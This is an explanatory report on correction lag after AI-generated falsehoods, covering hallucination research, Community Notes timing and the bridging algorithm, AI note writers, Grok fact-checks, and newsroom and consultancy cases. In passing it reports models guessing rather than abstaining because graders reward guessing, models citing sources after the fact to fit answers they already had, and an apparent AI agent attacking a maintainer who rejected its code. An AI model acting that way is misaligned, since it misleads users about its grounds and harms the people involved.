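# How quickly corrections follow AI-generated falsehoods

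## What is an AI-generated falsehood, and what does correcting it involve?

An AI-generated falsehood is a false statement, quotation, reference, image or video that an AI system has produced, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. These falsehoods reach the public through chatbots such as ChatGPT, the summaries that Google places above its search results, newspapers, official reports, scientific papers and social media. A correction is any public act that marks the claim as false. It may be a fact-check, a note on a post, an editor's note, a removal, or a retraction, which is a publisher's formal withdrawal of an article or paper. People who study corrections want to know how long they take to appear and how many of the people who saw the falsehood also see the correction.

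Researchers have often sorted false claims by intent, using "misinformation" for honest error and "disinformation" for deceit. In *False and Misleading Information*, an evidence review for the British government's science office, Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that research and policy are moving away from this distinction. It is also awkward to apply to AI output, because a language model can produce the same false sentence on a propagandist's instruction or in answer to an ordinary question. Researchers call the second case a hallucination, meaning false output that a model presents as fact although nobody asked it to invent anything.

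### Why language models produce false statements

A language model is a program that generates text. In a first step called pretraining, its developers fit it to a very large collection of writing, so that it gives high probability to text resembling that collection. Pretraining favours truth only where truth leaves a pattern in the writing, as correct spelling does. A stranger's birthday leaves no pattern, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

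In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. They also proved that errors of this kind follow from pretraining even when the training text contains no errors. The proof uses the model to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half random plausible falsehoods. A statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a set probability. If this method missorts a share *e* of the statements, the text the model generates will be false at a rate of at least about 2*e*, less two terms that are small when false answers far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. A simpler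 rule of thumb applies to facts without a pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Real training text is worse than the proof assumes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when correct facts are rare or writers express them inconsistently.

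A model could avoid these falsehoods by answering "I don't know", and developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of this training to how models are graded. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

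Many systems now use retrieval, which means they search the web or a database and base the answer on what they find. This helps, but the model can still misread the pages. The best public figures on how often it reads them correctly come from a New York Times article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). At the newspaper's request, the startup Oumi ran 4,326 test questions through Google's search summaries in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had installed a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. As a result, answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to about 40 percent of the total. Google objected that the test questions contain mistakes and do not resemble real searches, and Oumi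 graded the answers with AI, which adds further errors. Even so, when summaries are right more often but harder to check, the remaining errors are harder to notice.

Some of these failures are misreadings. Google's summary stated that there was no record of the Classical Music Hall of Fame inducting Yo-Yo Ma, but linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him. In other cases the model may not have used the page at all. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can write an answer it already has and then cite whichever passage fits. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which up to 57 percent of citations arose this way. Conflicting sources also cause errors. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of AI research agents, found that a single plausible but wrong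 document could mislead them even when the available records contained the right answer.

### Four ways to the public

The simplest route is a direct answer, when someone asks a chatbot or search engine a question and it replies with something false. The EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news, though newer models have since replaced the systems it tested. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a more recent test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods but the summaries above search results did worse. The Times article estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure seems to assume that every one of Google's five trillion yearly searches produces a summary,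 so it is better read as an upper limit. The number of wrong answers matters less for corrections than how they are delivered. Each answer goes to one person, the same question may bring a different answer seconds later, and there is often no page where anyone could add a note.

A person can also publish AI text without catching its errors. Lawyers have filed such text in court, and governments have printed it in policy reports. The best-measured case is the invented reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers added to four large collections in 2025 contained about 147,000 invented references. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, scattered among real ones. Published text has a fixed location and a named author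 and publisher, so a reader who finds an error knows whom to tell.

Synthetic images and videos usually arrive through social media. In early March 2026, days after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a former French ambassador to Israel shared a fake video of missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv. Hundreds of accounts passed it on and tens of thousands of people watched it, according to *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026). Valenzuela and Herasimenka still consider text the greater danger. Their research panel reviewed 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants and concluded that people are growing more sceptical of AI images but often find false AI text more credible than the truth. If so, people should also take longer to complain about errors in text.

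Finally, some websites publish AI text that nobody has read. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,006 such news sites for NewsGuard by March 2026. To be listed, a site must carry a substantial amount of AI text, show strong evidence of publishing without significant human oversight, look like an ordinary news site and fail to disclose what it is. NewsGuard says the list grows by 300 to 500 sites a month. The true number is probably far higher, since *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone, although the two counts may not use the same criteria. Because no editor reads the text, complaints have to come from outside, and there may be nobody to answer them. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media, which buys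 struggling news sites and fills them with AI text, stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by the magazine Futurism. Stopping publication does not by itself mark the earlier errors as false.

A falsehood can travel by more than one of these routes. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window, most replied that it was real. In another test, a Gemini model made a false claim about King Charles and cited fake news articles as evidence.

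### The stages of a correction

A full correction has six stages, and most errors never reach the last one. Someone notices a possible error, someone confirms it, and someone publishes a correction. Then the audience sees the correction, people fix copies of the error, and AI systems incorporate the correction.

An error can go uncorrected because the people who notice it don't report it. Scott Maier, a journalism professor who studied American newspapers well before chatbots, asked people quoted in news stories whether the stories were accurate. Only about one in ten of those who found a mistake told the paper, he wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, and 130 complaints led to only four published corrections. Many of the mistakes were trivial, so the figures overstate the neglect of serious ones.

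Verification can take a minute or several days. NewsGuard checked a supposed iPhone video with two detection tools, which put the chance that AI had made it at 100 and 76.4 percent. Invented references can take several checks to confirm, even though a work either exists or it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues failed to match 4.9 percent of references on their first pass and 1.54 percent after cleaning up the data, before a final search of Google Scholar. More than two-thirds of the references that were unmatched at first were garbled titles, non-academic items or other false alarms.

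It isn't always clear what counts as publishing a correction. News organisations sometimes "scrub" a false story, deleting it without explanation, so people who believed it don't learn that it was false. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) faced a similar question in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. They counted a citation of a retracted paper as corrected if editors had removed it or put a warning in the article's text. They did not count a tag that a program had added to the reference list, since most readers never look there.

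Their study also indicates how slowly people fix copies. Of 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers, 71.6 percent needed repair, and these went unrepaired for a median of 1,344 days, more than three and a half years. Most of the papers did not involve AI errors, but Wikipedia relies on the same volunteers to correct articles based on AI-written papers. Full Fact put its questions to AI models again after publishing its fact-checks and found that some changed their answers and others did not. Google replied that the charity had tested outdated models.

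### Correction lag and reach

Correction lag is the time from a falsehood's first publication to the first correction its audience could see, although published studies start measuring at different moments. Reach is the share of the falsehood's audience that also sees the correction.

Suppose a local news site publishes an article on 2 March with a quotation that a chatbot invented and attributed to the mayor. Sharing peaks on 5 March. The mayor's office complains on 12 March, and the editor adds a note on 14 March. The lag is twelve days from publication, nine from the peak of sharing, and two from the first complaint. If 20,000 people read the false quotation and 600 of them later see the note, the correction's reach is 3 percent.

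Time from publication covers the whole period in which a reader could be misled. Time from the peak shows whether the correction came while people were still paying attention, and is negative if it came before the peak. Time from a complaint measures how fast the editor acts once told, so it makes an organisation that is slow to notice its own mistakes look faster than it is. Shi and colleagues instead counted from the paper's retraction or its first appearance on the Wikipedia page, whichever came later, because editors had no formal notice to act on before the retraction. Their figure of 1,344 days therefore excludes the years a flawed paper stood before its retraction.

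### Errors that nobody notices

An error that nobody notices has no correction date, so its delay can't be measured. An average delay calculated from known corrections leaves out these errors and is therefore too short.

Epidemiologists also face this problem. Doctors usually learn of an infection only once symptoms appear, so early in an outbreak the records include infected people who fell ill quickly and miss those who will fall ill later. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, call this right truncation and warn that ignoring it leads to an underestimate of the mean delay. If *T* is the true lag and a researcher can see only lags up to some limit *a*, the observed average is E[*T* | *T* ≤ *a*], which is smaller than E[*T*] whenever some lags exceed *a*.

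The average correction time can be much longer when uncorrected errors are included. For example, if six of ten errors are corrected after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 days, and the other four remain uncorrected after 100 days, the average is two days for the corrected six and at least 41 days for all ten. The median rises much less, from two days to three, but only because more than half of the errors have been corrected.

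Retractions of cancer papers illustrate the bias. *Retractions in cancer research*, a survey of 571 withdrawn papers, found an average delay of almost 24 years for papers from before 1995, 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004, and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. The survey's search ended in 2015, so a paper from 2012 could have a delay of three years at most. Journals may well have sped up, but because of this cutoff, the roughly tenfold drop in the average is not a reliable measure of how much.

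The remedy is to start from a list of errors rather than a list of corrections. Shi and colleagues could do this because they had a list of retracted papers and could find every recorded citation of them, corrected or not. They counted a citation still standing at the end of the study as having lasted at least that long, which statisticians call right censoring. Such lists are rare for AI errors. An audit found invented references in 2,810 medical papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The University of Eastern Finland reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of them. An average lag for this group would therefore be based on only about 45 papers, and the median lag for the whole group cannot be calculated until publishers have acted on at least half of them.

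Zhao and colleagues found a way to count errors that nobody has flagged. Some share of references always fails to match any catalogue, because of typing mistakes or obscure sources, and that share was roughly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues attributed the rise since then to language models. The method gives a total without identifying which references are false, and it requires a public archive with records from before ChatGPT. Private chatbot answers leave no such archive, so even the number of uncorrected errors in them is mostly guesswork.

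## How long do corrections take on social media?

Social media leaves a better record than private chatbot answers. Every post has a time stamp, and X, formerly Twitter, releases data on all the corrections its users propose and how other users rate them. Most research on how long corrections take is therefore about X, and much of it covers falsehoods that people made without AI.

Two studies from 2016 serve as a baseline. *Hoaxy* (2016), by Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, collected tweets linking to sites known for false stories and tweets linking to fact-checking sites, and found that the sharing of fact-checks trailed the sharing of false stories by about 13 hours. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media by Looking at Conversational Threads* (2016), by Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, followed rumours about nine news events until evidence confirmed or debunked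 them. True rumours typically took about 2 hours to resolve, while false ones, the group that includes AI-generated falsehoods, took about 14. One likely reason is that a single official statement can confirm that something happened, while showing that it didn't happen takes more work.

### Professional fact-checks

In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) examined 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours that researchers had logged on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers had covered 63 of them, or 47 percent, with a median delay of four days after the rumour first appeared. By then, on average, people had already shared 79 percent of the posts that spread it.

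The four-day delay is hard to compare with Hoaxy's 13 hours because the two studies measured from different points. Hoaxy compared two waves of sharing, while Wack and colleagues counted from the first post, which may have attracted little attention for a while. They also probably missed some corrections, because they counted a page only if it called itself a fact-check, came from an outlet with a good rating for accuracy and neutrality, and appeared in the first ten Google results.

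Popularity had little effect on whether a rumour was fact-checked. Fact-checkers covered 14 of the 26 most viral rumours, or 54 percent. The type of claim mattered more. They covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to voting. Perhaps they could settle the first kind with public data, while the second often depended on what had happened at one polling station.

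### How a Community Note reaches the public

Community Notes, which began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, relies on volunteers to correct posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. Once their ratings have matched the eventual verdicts on those notes often enough, they can write a note on any post. Other users can request a note, and if enough of them do, X alerts its most successful note writers.

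The note's writer explains what is wrong with the post, usually with a link to a source, and labels the post either misleading or not misleading. Only notes that label the post misleading can appear in public (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). At first, only contributors see the note. They rate it Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0).

A majority of Helpful ratings isn't enough. X uses what it calls a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out its main formula, which in simplified notation is:

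predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + (*v* × *w*)

Here *m* is a baseline for all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater tends to be, and *h* is the helpfulness of the note. *v* and *w* are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. Every hour a program finds the values that best fit all the ratings. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters don't, the product *v* × *w* accounts for the pattern and *h* stays low. To appear in public, a note must normally have an *h* of at least 0.40 and a *w* between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several smaller checks.

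The program also pulls *h* towards zero when a note has few ratings. For a note with *k* ratings, *h* is about *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9), where *r* is the average support after allowing for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. With 10 ratings, *r* must reach 0.76 for the note to pass. With 50 ratings 0.47 is enough, and with 100 ratings 0.44. This makes it harder for a few friends of the author to push a note through, but a very good note can also fail because few people have rated it.

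A note that passes appears beneath the post after another 30 to 60 minutes. Its status can still change until X locks it two weeks after the note was written. Notes without a verdict keep the status Needs More Ratings, and the public never sees them.

### Hours to a note and hours to a verdict

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, timed the two main stages for 30,791 English-language notes on health posts, up to August 2025. The first note came a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict came a median of 7.2 hours after the note. For a quarter of posts, the first note took more than 23 hours, and a tenth of the verdicts took more than 76 hours. But 87.9 percent of the notes never left the rating stage.

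The 7.2-hour figure therefore covers only the one note in eight that got a verdict. Of the 3,713 notes with a verdict, raters found 2,971 Helpful and 742 Not Helpful, and a Not Helpful verdict leaves the post without a correction. Wu and colleagues also give a combined median of 17.6 hours, but they added the two medians together, which doesn't generally give the median of the total. In a later collection of 48,295 health notes, *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar share, 13.1 percent, had a verdict by October 2025.

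Estimates for posts on other subjects are similar. Mohammadi and colleagues cite two studies in which notes took an average of 15 and 24 hours to appear beneath a post, and Laprevotte cites a third in which they took 26 hours. These averages exclude notes that never appeared, and a few very slow notes can raise them substantially.

Other users usually dispute misleading posts on X long before a Community Note is written. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, used a language model to search 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts for ones that disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence. The first such reply came after a median of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, while the first note came after 9.7 hours. On 99.4 percent of the posts, a critical reply came before the note.

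If a critical reply counts as a correction, the typical lag on X is six minutes. That definition is too generous, because Zhang and colleagues classified replies by intent and didn't check whether they were right. The model they used also makes mistakes, and with about 1,200 replies per post, a single misclassified early reply would be enough to make the delay look very short. Replies that linked to a fact-checking site are better evidence, and only 49.8 percent of those came before the first note. Still, the quick replies suggest that someone usually suspects a misleading post within minutes. Most of the delay comes afterwards, while people gather evidence and agree on it.

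### AI-generated images and video

The largest comparison of AI-generated with other misleading media uses CONVEX, a collection of about 150,000 pairs of posts and notes from January 2021 to January 2026. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorts the posts into three types: miscaptioned (real pictures or videos with a false description), edited (real pictures or videos that were altered) and AI-generated (synthetic pictures or videos). The table gives the median wait for a first note and the share of posts on which at least one note reached a verdict.

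| Type of media | First note, images | First note, video | Posts with a verdict, images | Posts with a verdict, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 9.4 hours | 9.1 hours | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| Edited | 8.5 hours | 9.8 hours | 30.4% | 29.9% |
| AI-generated | 11.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 30.5% | 36.2% |

AI-generated posts wait two to three hours longer than miscaptioned ones for a first note. After that, AI video does better than the other types, while AI images do about as well as edited ones. Raters also found 81.4 percent of the notes on AI video Helpful, against about 71 percent for other video. (These percentages must refer to notes with a verdict, since most posts never got one.)

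Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated media often contain visible flaws, so raters can agree once someone points them out. Note writers can also cite detection tools or a chatbot's analysis, which gives raters shared evidence. This explanation is plausible, but the advantage may not last. They also tested AI-image detectors and found that the detectors performed worse on more recent images because image generators had improved.

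The slow start may have to do with what the posts are about. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts with displayed notes, of which 7.3 percent contained AI-generated content. The AI posts were more often entertainment, came from smaller accounts, and were more likely to go viral. A language model rated them less believable and less harmful. In CONVEX, AI posts tended to draw likes, while miscaptioned posts drew replies and reposts. People who enjoy a fake video without arguing about it may take longer to report it.

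The comparison calls for caution for several reasons. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned the labels with keywords and a vision-language model, both of which used the text of the note. When they checked 600 pairs by hand, they agreed with 87 to 95 percent of the labels, with the lowest agreement for AI video. A note that plainly calls a video AI-generated makes the post more likely to get that label, and probably also makes it easier for raters to agree. If a note writer mistook a synthetic video for real footage with a wrong caption, the post may well have been labeled miscaptioned. The AI group could therefore contain too many easy cases. AI posts also became more common over the period, so part of the difference may come from changes in Community Notes itself.

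A more basic problem is that CONVEX includes only posts with notes, so the 11.3-hour figure excludes convincing AI videos that nobody questioned, as well as posts that X or their authors had removed. The paper's summary describes AI content as reaching consensus "more quickly", but this refers to the number of notes it took to reach a verdict, not to hours. AI video took 1.26 notes and other video took about 1.4. A verdict can also be Not Helpful.

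### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run programs that propose notes. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes the public saw.

The largest of these programs, the Community Writer, comes from X's own team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The program receives a feed of posts that users have flagged or asked X's chatbot Grok about, and estimates which are likely to get a Helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search for evidence and write drafts, and other models reject the weak ones. After the program submits a note, it checks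 the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

In June 2026 this program wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the Helpful ones, while using 22 percent of the ratings. When another writer also covered a post, the program had the first surviving note 60 percent of the time. Across all writers, the number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues are evaluating their own system. AI writers may not account for all of this growth, because X also introduced a second scoring model in November 2025, which Laprevotte says publishes notes with fewer ratings.

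The program still can't act on a post until people become suspicious of it. The median post was 185 minutes old when it entered the broadest feed and 604 minutes old when it entered the narrowest, where more users had asked for a note. Drafting a note takes much less time. Fu and colleagues' experimental system produced a candidate note in under two minutes on average, although an AI judge, not X's raters, assessed the notes' quality.

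An independent field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), had more mixed results. It compared 1,614 notes that an AI writer submitted on X between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum liked the AI notes better, but only 13.1 percent of them were displayed, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. The AI writer usually submitted its notes after the human ones because X gave it a post only after enough users had flagged it, and its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

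The think tank R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to contradict this. It found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. But this analysis compared notes on different posts. People write notes on anything they like, including posts that few others will see, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. The comparison on shared posts is fairer to human writers, although it covers only one AI program, which is older than the Community Writer described by Miller and colleagues.

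It is less clear that AI writers help with AI-generated falsehoods in particular. According to the R Street Institute, AI writers marked 39.4 percent of their notes as dealing with manipulated media, compared with 13.3 percent for human writers. But in Li and Bakker's test, posts about AI-generated content were among the few where raters had little or no preference for the AI-written notes. Their program had no reverse image search or other specialised tool for spotting synthetic media, so one with such tools might do better.

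### Is rating the bottleneck?

In the health data, waiting for a note took longer than waiting for a verdict, so writing notes faster could save time, but it wouldn't remove the wait for a verdict. R Street Institute found a median of 6.0 hours from submission to verdict for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if a program had a note ready the moment a post appeared, a typical successful note would still take about six hours to go public.

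Rating also keeps most notes from being displayed. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X displayed 91,670, or about one in nine. AI writers, which expanded most during this period, have added many notes and corrections.

Some of these notes lack raters. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for display at 10 ratings, and 54 percent of the notes waiting for a verdict had fewer. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that fell short only on the helpfulness score in a reconstruction of X's main scoring model. About a third had good enough ratings on average and needed only more ratings like those they already had. Time alone was unlikely to help, since raters lose interest quickly. Among the older notes in this third, 69 percent received no ratings from established raters after their first three days.

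The other two-thirds would probably fail however many people rated them. R Street Institute found a similar split among AI notes. Of roughly 22,500 awaiting a decision, it classed 7,040 as short of ratings. A filter had blocked the rest because their support came mainly from one political side. So rating is the main limit on how many corrections appear, but a shortage of raters seems to explain only about a third of the stalled notes. The rest fail because X requires agreement across political lines, or because the notes aren't good enough.

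X could display notes sooner by loosening its criteria. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already displayed, with some safeguards. When replayed on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. A sample of raters whom X had chosen at random liked these about as much as the notes that only X's system had approved. For notes that both systems displayed, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours. The average is higher because the rule sped up the slowest notes the most. But the rule would be easier to abuse, since five colluding accounts could get 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted displayed, compared with 4.0 percent under the present system. The replay can't show how people would have behaved if the notes had appeared.

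X is also trying notes that people and AI improve together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a note after someone flags a post, and human contributors rate the draft. This may produce better notes, but it still depends on volunteers' time.

### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

Many users reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note, and Grok usually answers in public within seconds. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a similar service on X. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues that counted about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

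The same study compared Grok 3 with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. *Asking Grok* (2026) reports about 54 percent for Grok from the same research, perhaps because of a different version or a different way of counting. Either figure is fairly close to the level of agreement among the fact-checkers, but that level was low, so the test shows little about how often Grok was right. The sample was also small, and X has since moved to newer models.

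Wack and Warren compared Perplexity's verdicts only with Grok's. They gave a Perplexity model posts that Grok had already judged. When the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two AI systems can make the same mistakes, especially if they find the same web pages.

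Grok covers many posts that Community Notes doesn't. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Contributors had written notes on 15.6 percent of them, and X had displayed a note on only 3.3 percent. These figures overstate the gap, because Grok judged about half of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict, and true posts need no correction. Only about 5 percent of the questions Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, so most of this activity has little to do with synthetic media.

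When a post had a Community Note, the median note was written only half an hour after the first question to Grok. People turn to both at about the same time, and Grok is hours faster mainly because its answers go public without anyone rating them first, which means its errors do too. Only 30.4 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers have no easy way to check them.

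## How long do corrections take when newspapers, governments and firms publish AI errors?

A newspaper or consulting firm can correct an error without a vote among raters, and one editor can change an article in minutes. In practice, these corrections have taken from a few hours to about eight months, and some publishers have made none.

The lag is the time to notice, from publication until someone first objects in public or to the publisher, plus the time to act, from that objection to the publisher's own correction. Another outlet sometimes exposed the error sooner, but the table below doesn't count that as the correction because the original still contained the error. Most of the press cases come from Tobitt (2026), *AI in journalism*, a running list kept by the trade magazine Press Gazette.

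| Publisher and error | Published | First flagged | Corrected | Lag in days (notice + act) | Form of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, invented quotations | A Friday in early 2026 | Same day, apparently by the man misquoted | Same day | 0 (0 + 0) | Removal, editor's note later |
| Sacramento Bee, several people's accounts merged | April 2026 | Soon after, by an editor | Soon after | Not known, but short | Silent edit |
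| New York Times, invented quotation | 14 April 2026 | 15 April, by a reader | 1 May | 17 (1 + 16) | Editors' note and new quotation |
| Mississippi Free Press, AI column by a fake author | 7 April 2026 | April, by its own opinion editor | April | 23 at most | Editor's note in place of the text |
| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, probably invented quotations | September 2025 | By October, by an editor in Toronto | 31 October 2025 | 31 to 60 | Removal and published apology |
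| Australian government, Deloitte report with invented references | 14 August 2025 | 22 August, by an academic through a journalist | 3 October | 50 (8 + 42) | Reissue and partial refund |
| *The Future of Truth*, a book with invented quotations | 12 May 2026 | 17 May, by a reporter | By 6 October | 147 at most (5 + up to 142) | New edition |
| Science magazine, apparently AI-written article by an impersonator | About June 2026 | About September, by the journalist impersonated | 16 September | About 90, mostly to notice | Removal and editor's note |
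| KPMG, report with false claims and references | October 2025 | June 2026, by an AI-detection company | June 2026 | About 240, nearly all to notice | Removal |
| News-USA Today, invented staff of a campaign group | April to June 2026 | By 9 June, by the group | Not by late June | Still open | None |

Reporters wrote about these cases because they were embarrassing or involved well-known names, so they are not a random sample. Errors that nobody found are missing, which makes corrections look faster than they are. Most fixes that editors quietly made within an hour are also missing, which makes corrections look slower. An average of these rows would mean very little, but the individual histories show where the time went.

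### Two invented quotations

The fastest dated correction was at Ars Technica, an American technology site. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain popular charting software, had blogged about an apparent AI agent that published an attack on him after he rejected its code. Ars Technica covered the story on a Friday afternoon and attributed sentences to his blog that weren't in it. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, Shambaugh added to his blog that he had neither said nor written them, and Ars Technica pulled the article later that Friday.

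Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, had asked an AI tool to copy passages from the blog word for word. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Tobitt reports that Ars Technica later fired him.

Counting the lag as zero days slightly understates it, because the editor's note explaining the fabrication went up on a later day. Until then, the old link led to an error page, so a reader who had believed the quotations and returned would have found the article gone without learning that part of it was false. Even so, conditions were nearly ideal for a quick correction, because Shambaugh was very likely to read an article about himself and anyone could compare the quotations with a single public blog post.

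A reader challenged a quotation in The New York Times almost as quickly. On 14 April 2026 the paper quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. The next day a reader named Iris, who had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the line, replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky. On 1 May the Times replaced the line with a real quotation from an April speech and added a note explaining that an AI tool had presented a summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation.

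A Times spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not being a regular Bluesky user, according to Cyca (2026) in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. If so, the newsroom didn't know about the complaint for much of the sixteen days. "Time to act" therefore covers two delays, one before the complaint reaches someone who can fix the error and one after. The Times hasn't said when it learned of the problem, so the length of each is unknown. An email to the editors might have worked faster, but in Maier's newspaper research, 130 complaints produced only four corrections.

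The tool had also given the reporter links to a video of the speech, so checking the words before publication would have taken minutes. The quotation had run on page A7 of the printed paper, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, so an online note couldn't correct it for people who read it only in print.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

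Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, charged the Australian government A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. This is the best-documented case in the table because the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released emails about it.

An early chance to catch the problem came three days before Deloitte delivered its final report. On 1 July 2025, a department official sent the firm a list of faulty footnote links and called them formatting issues, according to a second set of the department's emails. Most of the addresses contained a stray space, but three led to pages that didn't exist. A dead link can indicate an invented reference, but it can also be an ordinary mistake.

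The department put the report online on 14 August, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). July is the date on the report itself and in press reports. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. Rudge told the Associated Press (2025) that he knew at once something was wrong, because the title fell outside Crawford's field. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

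On Friday 22 August a journalist sent the findings to the department, which forwarded them to Deloitte early that afternoon. At 4:24 p.m. Deloitte shared a draft press statement conceding that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". At 8:35 p.m., about seven hours after receiving the findings, it sent the department a letter that admitted errors in the footnotes and listed replacements. A corrected report appeared on the department's website six weeks later.

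Part of that delay came from finding more errors. On 27 August the journalist wrote again about an invented quotation from a federal judge, attributed to two paragraphs that the court order doesn't contain. The department asked Deloitte to check every reference, and its own staff went through the footnotes and found several works they couldn't trace. Deloitte delivered the new version on 26 September, and the department published it a week later. Tadros and Karp (2025) pointed out in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that this was the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. A careful review of a 237-page report takes time, but the department could have put a warning on the download page before the review was finished. A warning on the evening of 22 August would have cut the lag from 50 days to eight.

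Deloitte took longer to explain the cause. On 2 September it told the finance department that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Six days later the employment department complained that nobody had told it about this, and demanded A$97,587 back.

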